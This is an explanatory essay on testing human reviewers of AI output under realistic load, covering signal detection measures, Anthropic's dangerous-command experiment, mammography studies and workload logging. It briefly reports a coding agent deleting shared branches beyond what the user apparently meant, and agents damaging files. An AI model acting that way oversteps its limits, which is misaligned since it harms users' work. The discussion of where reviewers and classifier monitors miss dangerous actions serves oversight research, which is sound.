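# Testing human reviewers of AI output under realistic volume and time pressure

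## What a reviewer of AI output decides and how accuracy is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced, or an action it proposes to take, before it has any effect. This person, the reviewer, approves, rejects or corrects each output or proposed action, which is called an item. Developers often cite such review as a reason to consider a system safe, and some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people keep meaningful control over high-risk AI (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). How much safety the review adds depends on how often the reviewer stops the items that should be stopped. This can be measured, but the measure must be chosen with care because the same reviewer can look excellent or nearly useless depending on which one is used.

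### Three review jobs

Reviewers commonly have to approve the next action of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself, running commands and changing files as it goes. By default, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long had to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side copies of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A reviewer has to notice this kind of problem in a line or two of text, among many harmless prompts. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment described there, a research vendor had 1,053 paid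 testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Checking finished work is a different task, because the agent hands over a whole program or report. The reviewer has more to read, and the fault may lie in something the agent left out. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. One function had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code passed the automatic checks even though it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, since the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might well not have. Across all the tasks with a hidden defect, participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures,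 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who talked about this kind of review more than any other and rarely watched an agent while it worked. One reads every line. Others described large volumes of code they had not written and the need to reread it all after each correction.

The third job is judging items that an automated monitor has flagged, which are the only ones the reviewer sees. In some security settings, a face recognition algorithm declares a match when two photographs score above a set similarity threshold, and a person then decides whether the match is right. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, mixed with true matches. The volunteers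 rejected about 92% of the false matches that arose at lenient thresholds and 79% of those that passed the strictest. They also rejected a third of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

In all three jobs, an item is either good or bad, and the reviewer either approves it or objects. This gives four possible outcomes: the reviewer catches a bad item, misses a bad item, raises a false alarm over a good item, or approves a good item.

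Someone has to define a "bad" item before counting anything. In the face-matching task, it is a false match. In a queue of suspicious agent actions, it is an action that really is dangerous, and the serious mistake is to dismiss it as another false alert. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same scheme to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness first. "Catching" a bad item also needs a definition. In four of the cases that Dissanayake and colleagues traced, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Their figure of 28 counts repairs, so it excludes these four cases, which a count of objections would have included.

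The catch rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that the reviewer stops. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, so it is a property of the queue, not the reviewer. The share of objections that are correct, which statisticians call precision or positive predictive value, depends on all three. Engineers often report a false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the catch rate. Doctors call the catch rate "sensitivity", but psychologists use that word for something else, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

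A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer can catch every bad item by refusing everything. In one browser game, players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer reports that 35% of players stopped every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which deletes the files from an earlier build, 45% of the time.

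Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, combines the two kinds of mistake into one number, but it is a poor measure when bad items are rare. If 0.5% of items are bad, a person who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time. In the browser game, about 34% of the commands were threats, so the same person would be right only about 66% of the time.

Suppose a more conscientious reviewer checks 10,000 items with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the results at two base rates.

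| | Half of items bad | 0.5% of items bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 5,000 | 50 |
| Caught | 4,500 | 45 |
| Missed | 500 | 5 |
| Good items | 5,000 | 9,950 |
| False alarms | 250 | about 498 |
| Share of objections that are correct | about 95% | about 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | about 95% |
| Accuracy of approving everything | 50% | 99.5% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but when bad items are rare, eleven out of every twelve objections are mistaken, and the reviewer's overall accuracy is lower than that of someone who approves everything without looking. The 0.5% rate of bad items is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one. Wolfe writes that in North American breast-cancer screening there are likely to be three or four cancers for every thousand women. The true rate for AI agents will vary between deployments.

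The 8% also matters for queues with two stages. If the first check is an automated monitor with these same rates, it flags about 543 items for a human reviewer, and 45 of them are bad. The 8% of the monitor's objections that are correct is then the base rate for the reviewer. The reviewer sees a much higher proportion of bad items than the raw stream contains, though most are still harmless, and never sees the five bad items that the monitor missed.

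### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers can differ in their catch rates because one sees faults that the other cannot, or because both see the same things and one is readier to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates these causes. Langer and colleagues proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI.

The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad items look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so a clumsy piece of good work can seem worse than a polished piece of bad work. The impressions can be plotted as two overlapping bell curves, one for good items and one for bad. The reviewer objects whenever an impression passes a certain level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. *Beyond Accuracy*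 (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer in the same two terms: how different good and bad work appear to it, and at what point it switches from accepting to rejecting.

Both follow from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. In the standard form, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to the question of when language models should act, the formulas are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

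c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z gives the point on a bell curve (with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one) that has a given percentage of the curve's area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the area lies to the left of the middle. Similarly, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93, and c is −½ (1.282 − 1.645), or about 0.18.

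If the average good item is at zero on the scale of suspicion, the average bad item is at 2.93, and the reviewer objects to anything above 1.645. Five per cent of good items and 90% of bad ones lie above that line. The line is 0.18 above the midpoint between the peaks of the two curves, which is 1.46, and this distance is c. A positive c means that the reviewer wants more evidence of a fault before objecting, while a negative c means that the reviewer objects more readily. A d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer could not tell good items from bad ones at all.

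The sign of c depends on which answer counts as "yes", which can confuse a reader who compares studies. Edakoth and colleagues count "same person" as yes and report c = 0.46 for the false matches from lenient thresholds, which means their volunteers leaned towards rejection. If objecting to a match counted as yes, c would be −0.46. Sensitivity, which is the same under either choice, fell from 1.81 on the lenient-threshold pairs to 1.24 on the pairs from the strictest setting.

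Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that d′ is unaffected by the criterion only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Testing this requires graded answers, such as the seven-point certainty scale the face-matching volunteers used, rather than approve-or-reject decisions. The function z also has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so d′ cannot be calculated for a reviewer who catches all of a handful of bad items. Edakoth and colleagues, who showed each volunteer only twelve pairs, estimated sensitivity for the group instead of for each person. Chen and colleagues applied a standard small correction to extreme rates.

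Separating sensitivity from the criterion is useful even when the separation is approximate, because the two faults call for different remedies. Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion, and that remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead. Chen and colleagues saw the criterion shift the other way, towards rejecting more, in overseers that were AI models. When a recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully someone had checked it, the models still caught nearly every planted error, but the most susceptible model's rate of wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%. A catch rate alone can't show whether a reviewer's sensitivity or criterion is at fault. Anthropic's 13.6% figure comes without a false-alarm rate for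 the same testers, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise a dangerous command or were hardly looking for one.

### Quiet tests and loaded tests

Neither formula contains the base rate. If a reviewer behaves the same way in a test and at work, the catch rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ and c all carry over, and only the share of objections that are correct and the overall accuracy need to be recalculated for the new mix of items. Whether the reviewer does behave the same way has to be tested by experiment.

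There is reason to doubt it, because tests of reviewers seldom resemble the job. A quiet test has few items, ample time and usually a high base rate. In the face-matching study, volunteers judged twelve pairs, nine of them false, with no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may have biased people towards answering "different". In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant had six short tasks, and the agent's code was defective in four of them. Both teams had good reason to include so many errors, since a study of errors needs enough of them to examine. But Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that empirical work on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

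A loaded test reproduces the volume, pace, session length and base rate of the real job. Many tests reproduce only some of these conditions. The browser game was timed but had far too many threats to be realistic, as its developer acknowledges. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous prompt per session, which is more realistic, but the testers were not working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated.

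A reviewer's catch rate can fall under load because the reviewer has become worse at telling good items from bad, or because the reviewer has become less willing to flag items. Suppose the reviewer with the 90% catch rate drops to 75% under load. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, d′ has fallen from 2.93 to 2.32, which means the reviewer distinguishes good items from bad less well. If the false-alarm rate has also dropped, to 1.2%, d′ is still 2.93 and only the criterion has moved, from 0.18 to 0.79. People tend to miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare, in large part because their criterion shifts in this way. In either case, among 10,000 items with 50 bad ones, the reviewer now misses twelve or thirteen instead of five. But where the criterion has moved, false alarms fall from about 498 to about 121 and overall accuracy rises from 95% to nearly 99%, so a manager who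 tracked only accuracy would record an improvement.

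## Whether results from quiet tests hold under working conditions

### A dangerous prompt in the middle of a session

The experiment behind Anthropic's 13.6% figure comes closer to testing people under working conditions than most research on reviewers of AI. Anthropic showed each of the 1,053 testers one dangerous command partway through a coding session. It changed only the text of the permission prompt, so nothing dangerous ran, and the testers did not know that Anthropic was studying how they responded to these prompts.

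Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, its automated classifier, which decides whether a command may run without asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
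| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these counts, adding the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, for a total of 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

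With this many testers, the margin of sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, so the doubts are about what the figure measures.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This drop is what we would expect if people stop reading after many uneventful approvals. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, or their tasks may have produced many routine requests. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point or how many testers saw it late. The classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session was, which suggests that the drop did not happen because later commands were less obviously dangerous.

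Even taken at face value, the decline over the session accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers who saw the command early still approved it about 83% of the time.

Anthropic's experiment had no comparison group of similar testers judging the same commands in quiet conditions, one at a time, with no coding to do and plenty of dangerous commands among them. Without one, the cause of the low catch rate is unclear. If such a group had caught 90%, the working conditions would have been the likely cause, whereas 30% would have meant that most testers either could not recognise a dangerous command or did not much care. Players of the browser game described earlier, who knew they were hunting for threats, missed only about one in three, but they were different people judging different commands. The experiment therefore shows that the catch rate can be very low in conditions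 that resemble work, but not how much a quiet test of the same people would have overstated it.

It is also hard to say whether developers at work would do better or worse than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted folder. Developers protecting months of their own code might look more carefully. But they might also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real command can be as ambiguous as the request to clean up old branches.

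Anthropic published the figures in its announcement that auto mode, the product being tested, would replace permission prompts as the default for most individual and team subscribers. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but the comparison may favour the product. The classifier is designed to block irreversible or destructive commands and those aimed outside the user's own environment, and Anthropic does not explain who chose the dangerous commands or how. If most of them were of the kinds the classifier targets, 89% overstates how well it catches dangerous commands in general. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier on these sessions, so part of its lead could come from flagging commands more readily. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

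The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on *Simon Willison's Weblog* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, and pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The announcement also claimed that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of that claim and preferred to limit the data and tools an agent can reach. Willison did not question the tester experiment, which still rests on one company's account.

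### The same mammograms at work and in a test

The closest direct comparisons between working conditions and a quiet test come from studies in which radiologists read the same mammograms in both. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 cases into the ordinary screening work of an urban hospital over nine months. Half showed cancer, and the other half came from women who had stayed free of it for at least two years. Each case had a fictitious name and identity number and went to one of 14 radiologists, who learned it was a test case only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. None of the radiologists reported having recognised a test case as out of place. The added cases raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancers remained rare.

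Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, in a single session of about three hours. This time they knew they were in a study. The first two rows of the table give the published results. A false alarm means that the radiologist reported a healthy woman's pictures as abnormal. The last two rows give d′ and c, calculated from those results.

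| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The laboratory result implied that six of 50 cancers would be missed in the clinic, but the actual number was 15. All 15 were detectable, since in the laboratory all six readers found the same seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

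The radiologists seem to have demanded more evidence in the clinic before flagging a problem, as usually happens when bad items are rare. They may also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but there are too few data to be sure. In a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent, chance could easily explain the difference in d′ but is unlikely to explain the shift in the criterion. The fall in false alarms was not statistically significant by itself.

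Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the rarity of cancer. In the clinic, radiologists had their normal workload, and their findings had consequences for real patients. The researchers could not vary rarity alone, because radiologists would have noticed if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with a realistic cancer rate would have needed thousands of healthy cases. The researchers argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, since people should try harder for patients they believe to be real. That is reasonable, but it does not separate the effect of rarity from the effects of workload or interruptions. For someone deciding whether to trust a test result, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, because an AI reviewer's job is likely to differ from a quiet test in all of these ways at once.

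### Why the clinic sometimes comes out ahead

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, got the opposite result. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had judged in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen there. Both sets contained more cancers than ordinary screening would. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions about whom to recall for further tests with the clinic's original decisions on the same mammograms. Performance was significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and the radiologists differed less from one another there (P < 0.01). Each radiologist read 276 to 300 examinations, according to Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*.

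Both findings can be true, because a test can take away help as well as pressure. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the clinic readings in the 2008 study used computer-aided diagnosis, software that marks suspicious areas, while the laboratory readings did not. Evans and colleagues used such marks with the same 100 cases in both settings, so neither setting had that advantage. A test of people who review AI output would remove help in a similar way if it showed a proposed command on a bare screen when the real job allows reviewers to open the project, read the earlier conversation or ask a colleague. Even without time pressure, such a test could make reviewers look worse than they are.

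The two studies also emphasise different measures. Evans and colleagues focused mainly on missed cancers, while Gur and colleagues judged the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together. A radiologist who becomes more reluctant to flag a case can therefore do worse on the first measure but as well or better on the second. This cannot be the whole explanation, because at the hospital Evans and colleagues studied, d′ was not higher in the clinic either.

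Workplace rules can produce that reluctance even without fatigue or time pressure. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced radiologists read a set of 200 cases, 20 of them with cancer, in three sessions. When the researchers capped recalls at 10% of cases, the median catch rate fell from 80% to 55% and the median false-alarm rate from 19% to 5%. By the formulas above, d′ barely changed (1.72 without the cap and 1.77 with it), so the radiologists could tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well as before, but c rose from 0.02 to 0.76 because they had to object less often. Soh and colleagues note that Australia's screening standards set a similar limit. A company that discourages its reviewers from holding up an agent's work would apply the same kind of pressure, and a test without that rule would not reproduce it.

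The choice of cases can also favour either the test or the clinic. Soh and colleagues had ten expert readers each reread up to 200 of their own past cases with no time limit. The researchers aimed to include ten cancers that each reader had originally caught and ten that the reader had missed, though for five readers they could not find enough missed ones. The readers tended to catch more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, but the selection alone would be expected to produce some increase. It set the clinical catch rate at about 50%, and a reader who usually does better than that will tend to score higher on a second reading. Selection can also favour the clinic, because many cancers come to light when someone in a clinic spots them, and a test built mostly from those cases will include few that the clinic missed.

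In that study, readers' test decisions agreed fairly well with their clinic decisions. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 when a separate group read one set twice under identical conditions. Agreement between test and clinic fell to 0.69 when the researchers withheld the women's earlier mammograms, which again suggests that results depend on whether a test supplies the information available at work.

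These studies don't provide a fixed correction for estimating working performance from a laboratory score. *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, a later editorial from the group behind the 2008 study, adds that radiologists may behave differently in the laboratory in ways that nobody can predict, and that even telling them to follow the clinic's recall target may not make them behave as they do in the clinic.

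### Whether a test can at least rank reviewers

Even if test scores don't match reviewers' accuracy at work, they might still show which reviewers are weaker. Miglioretti and colleagues checked this with 83 American radiologists, each of whom read one of four sets of 109 mammograms. Two years later, 48 of them read a fifth set. The researchers compared the scores with the same radiologists' records from ordinary practice.

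On average the radiologists caught 87% of cancers in practice and scored 69% on the test. This gap doesn't show that they did better at work, because the test contained difficult cases and its score measured agreement with an expert panel about whom to recall, rather than cancers caught. When the researchers compared the test readings with the clinics' original readings of the same cases, mostly by other radiologists, the catch rates were nearly identical (72% to 83% in the test sets, 73% to 83% in the clinic). A test score and a work record are comparable only if the items are equally hard and a catch is defined the same way.

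Radiologists' ranking in the test poorly predicted their ranking in practice. Across all the sets, the correlation between a radiologist's catch rate in the test and in practice was 0.15 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match in rank), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.46 for two sets with fewer and harder cancers (about 14% of cases, against 28% in others). This gives some support for making a test resemble the job, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69), and even 14% is far above the rate in real screening.

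*The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen and James, 2020) reports more favourable results from a national screening programme. Test scores rose and fell with real rates of cancer detection and recall. In their real work, readers whom the test classed as poor performers found 7.2 cancers per thousand women, compared with 7.9 for the others. A test can therefore help to identify a group that needs attention, but the difference is modest, and ranking readers doesn't show how many cancers the better ones miss.

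### Errors that people miss with plenty of time

In two recent experiments, people checked AI output under none of the usual pressures of the job and still did it badly. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer alone. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with a warning that such answers were usually but not always correct. They revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without other AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

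GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants' final answers were correct on 74%, or 73% if they had also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The difference between the groups was not significant, and neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without research.

The research even made people more confident in the model's wrong answers, though by less than in its right ones. Participants' explanations show how this happened, as many treated finding nothing against an answer as support for it. One who had just become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Specialists also thought that, for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39% of the research questions it suggested would lead a non-specialist towards the truth.

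These participants were mostly judging matters outside their competence, so a lawyer or surgeon might have done much better with the same 20 minutes. But many AI systems are useful because they provide knowledge their users lack. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who consulted a language model answered factual questions better than either people or the model alone. The researchers suggest that participants were, in part, answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Reviewers who work this way can look effective while the model is weak, but they will catch fewer of its errors as its knowledge surpasses theirs.

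Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation in the second experiment, because the reviewers were teachers checking a score. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was labelled as a person's or an AI's, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The experiment included 1,339 teachers, according to the news site Silicon Canals, and in the harsh version the work deserved an eight but had received a five. The screen showed everything the teachers needed to see the mistake.

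The researchers measured how far each teacher's corrected mark was from the right one. When the original score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger under the AI label than under the human one. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. More than half of the effect was associated with teachers crediting the harsh AI with more ability and responsibility. The teachers who deferred most were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The 22% compares two average errors, so we can't tell from it how many teachers left the harsh score unchanged. But a test that used only lenient scores, or that hid the AI label, would have missed the problem.

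A poor result in a quiet test is more informative than a good one. If reviewers do poorly when they have ample time and the AI output contains frequent errors, they are unlikely to do better when the pace is faster and errors are rarer, unless the job gives them tools or knowledge they lacked in the test. A good result shows only that reviewers can find the errors under the test's easier conditions.

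### What to ask of a reported accuracy figure

Soh and colleagues list four things that can keep test results from carrying over to the job: an artificial setting, simplified answer options, close scrutiny of the readers, and a larger share of abnormal cases than at work. Together with the problems above, these suggest questions to ask about any claim that human reviewers are accurate.

- What counted as a catch, and what was the false-alarm rate on good items from the same test?
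- How would someone who approved everything have scored?
- What share of the items was bad, and how does that compare with the real queue?
- How quickly did reviewers have to decide, and how many items had they already judged when a bad one appeared?
- Did they know that they were in a test, and did they know what kind of error to look for?
- Did they have the information, tools and answer options that they have at work, and the same reasons to care or to hold back from objecting?
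- Who chose the bad items, and could the choice favour the reviewers or whatever they were up against?
- Did anyone measure the same items, with the same or similar reviewers, under working conditions?
- How many bad items did each person see? (With one each, as in Anthropic's experiment, the result describes the group and cannot identify a reliable reviewer.)
- Did the organisation reporting the figure have a product or a policy that depended on it?

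## Recording the reviewers' real workload

To test reviewers under a realistic load, a team first has to measure their actual workload, and few teams seem to have done so. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, only 20% of whom said they logged or audited what their agents did. Even a full log of an agent's actions doesn't show how a person handled them.

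Two weeks of recording cover every weekday twice. Four weeks are better if the work follows a monthly cycle, such as a software release. Reviewers should know what the recording is for, and managers should not see individual times, because people who think someone is judging their speed may leave items open to look thorough.

### What to log

| What to record | How to record it | Why the test needs it |
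|---|---|---|
| Items per shift | Count items by reviewer and hour, including those that come back after a correction | Sets the volume |
| Time per item | Log when each item appears, when the reviewer opens it and when they decide | Sets the pace; an average can hide a mix of two-second clicks and ten-minute readings |
| Bursts and backlog | Note how many items are waiting every 15 minutes | People may hurry when the queue is long, even on an ordinary day |
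| Session length | Measure the time between real breaks | Sets how long reviewers work before a bad item appears |
| Interruptions and parallel tasks | Log switches to other windows and watch some shifts in person | Few reviewers do nothing but review |
| What the reviewer sees | Save the screen, with whatever is one click away | The test must give the same information and tools |
| Approval rate | Break it down by reviewer, type of item and time of day | A rise under pressure may mean lighter checking |
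| Quotas | Collect written targets and ask about unwritten ones | Targets can make people less willing to object |
| Cost of objecting | Time what happens after a rejection and note who complains | An objection that costs nothing in a test may cost half an hour at work |

A test can easily misrepresent what reviewers see on the job. Adding a plain explanation of each command would make the test easier than the real work, because most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Of the 290 reports of file damage by AI agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that did not show what the command would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script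 contains to run.

Interviews can uncover work that logs don't record. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that oversight included setting limits before the agent started, planning the task with it, watching it run and checking the result. Developers also took shortcuts when checking. Some treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. A test that made these developers read the code would not measure the job they normally do. But the interviews are a poor guide to how much time reviewers now need. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and participants mostly gave their agents small tasks.

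The record should also include deadlines. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read none of the code and ship it if it worked. Another objected to having to click something "every 10 seconds".

### What approval rates leave out

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the commands are bad. If 0.5% were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.5%. A 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful people who raise a few false alarms or from people who hardly read the prompts.

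Anthropic contrasts this figure with users' 39% rejection rate for plans, the outlines that the agent proposes before it starts a task. Users are clearly willing to object, which makes it more likely that they give single commands less thought. But people can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between 3% and 39% does not measure attention alone.

A record of prompts also leaves out every action that ran without one. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a quarter of all dangerous commands arose in sessions without prompts, reviewers who stopped 80% of the dangerous commands they saw would stop only 60% of the total. Replacing prompts with an automated check, as Anthropic did, changes what is left for people to review,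 so a team that does this needs to record the reviewers' workload again.

The review queue also changes as reviewers gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users. Counting only rejected prompts would miss these interruptions. Because reviewers' approvals can also drift over months or years, the log should note how long each person has been doing the job.

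Self-reports are not enough to establish how carefully reviewers read. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Reviewers who are careful with one type of item may also be less careful with another. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The log should therefore record code and commands separately.

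### Time in the queue and time spent reading

Most logs record the time between an item's appearance and the reviewer's decision. This overstates reading time if the reviewer was at lunch or working in another window, and understates it if they had already read the code while the agent was writing it. When someone approves fifty items with one click, dividing the elapsed time by fifty gives an average but not the time spent reading any particular item.

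Very fast decisions are the easiest to interpret. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) counted rejections within 0.3 seconds as blind, because pilot studies had shown that people who decided that quickly had not considered the suggestion. This cut-off suits short code suggestions, but a page of code would need a much higher one. It also catches only the most obvious cases, since a reviewer can take a minute over an item and spend most of it reading email.

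Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with people who rushed through their survey. They fitted two overlapping curves, one for fast responses and one for slow, to the completion times of respondents recruited through social media and referrals. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group, and they dropped responses that took less than 13 minutes. The same method could separate quick clicks from longer reviews, but it could not prove that anyone in the slower group was reading.

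An observer should therefore check the log by sitting with a few reviewers for several shifts, noting when they are reading, and comparing the notes with the recorded times. If reviewers read for about 40 of every 60 recorded seconds, the test should allow for the difference or include the same distractions.

### The capacity condition

Once the team knows how much work arrives and how much time people have, it can check whether proper review is possible at all. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition as:

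V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs to check one item to the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available.

Suppose five reviewers have six usable hours each a day, or 1,800 minutes in total. If an item needs four minutes, they can review 450 items a day. A queue of 1,500 items would take 6,000 minutes, so the team has only 30% of the time it needs, and clearing the queue in a day would take 17 reviewers. If the five check 450 items chosen at random, catch 90% of the bad ones among them and approve the other 1,050 unchecked, they will catch about 27% of all the bad items. They could instead spend 1.2 minutes on every item, but only a test at that pace can establish how many bad items they would catch.

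L must not come from the work log, because the condition would then appear to hold however overloaded the reviewers were. This team's log would show 1.2 minutes per item, and 1,500 × 1.2 is exactly 1,800. A better way to measure L is to give experienced reviewers a random set of items with no time limit and record how long they take to reach the required depth.

Rejecting items also takes time. If the reviewers reject 3% of the 1,500 items and spend ten minutes explaining and following up on each rejection, that takes 450 minutes, a quarter of the team's day. Reading time then falls from 1.2 minutes per item to 0.9. An item that returns after a correction adds to V again, since the developers in the interviews felt they had to reread all the code each time.

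Daily totals can also hide a shortage of reviewer time. A day with 450 items satisfies the condition, but if 300 of them arrive in the last two hours, the five reviewers have time for only 150 of those 300 before they go home.

Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and it can't predict how far accuracy will fall when time runs short. The supporting evidence comes from research on patent offices that Naito cites. When promotion left examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring may not solve the problem for long. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a team's capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years.

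### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Simple workload figures can reveal how little time reviewers spend on each case, as an older example from health insurance shows. In 2023 ProPublica reported that software at the American insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and that company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said signing fifty refusals took ten seconds.

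One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but more than 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, at one minute per claim. The total alone therefore rules out even a brief look at each file. Cigna had these totals and sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

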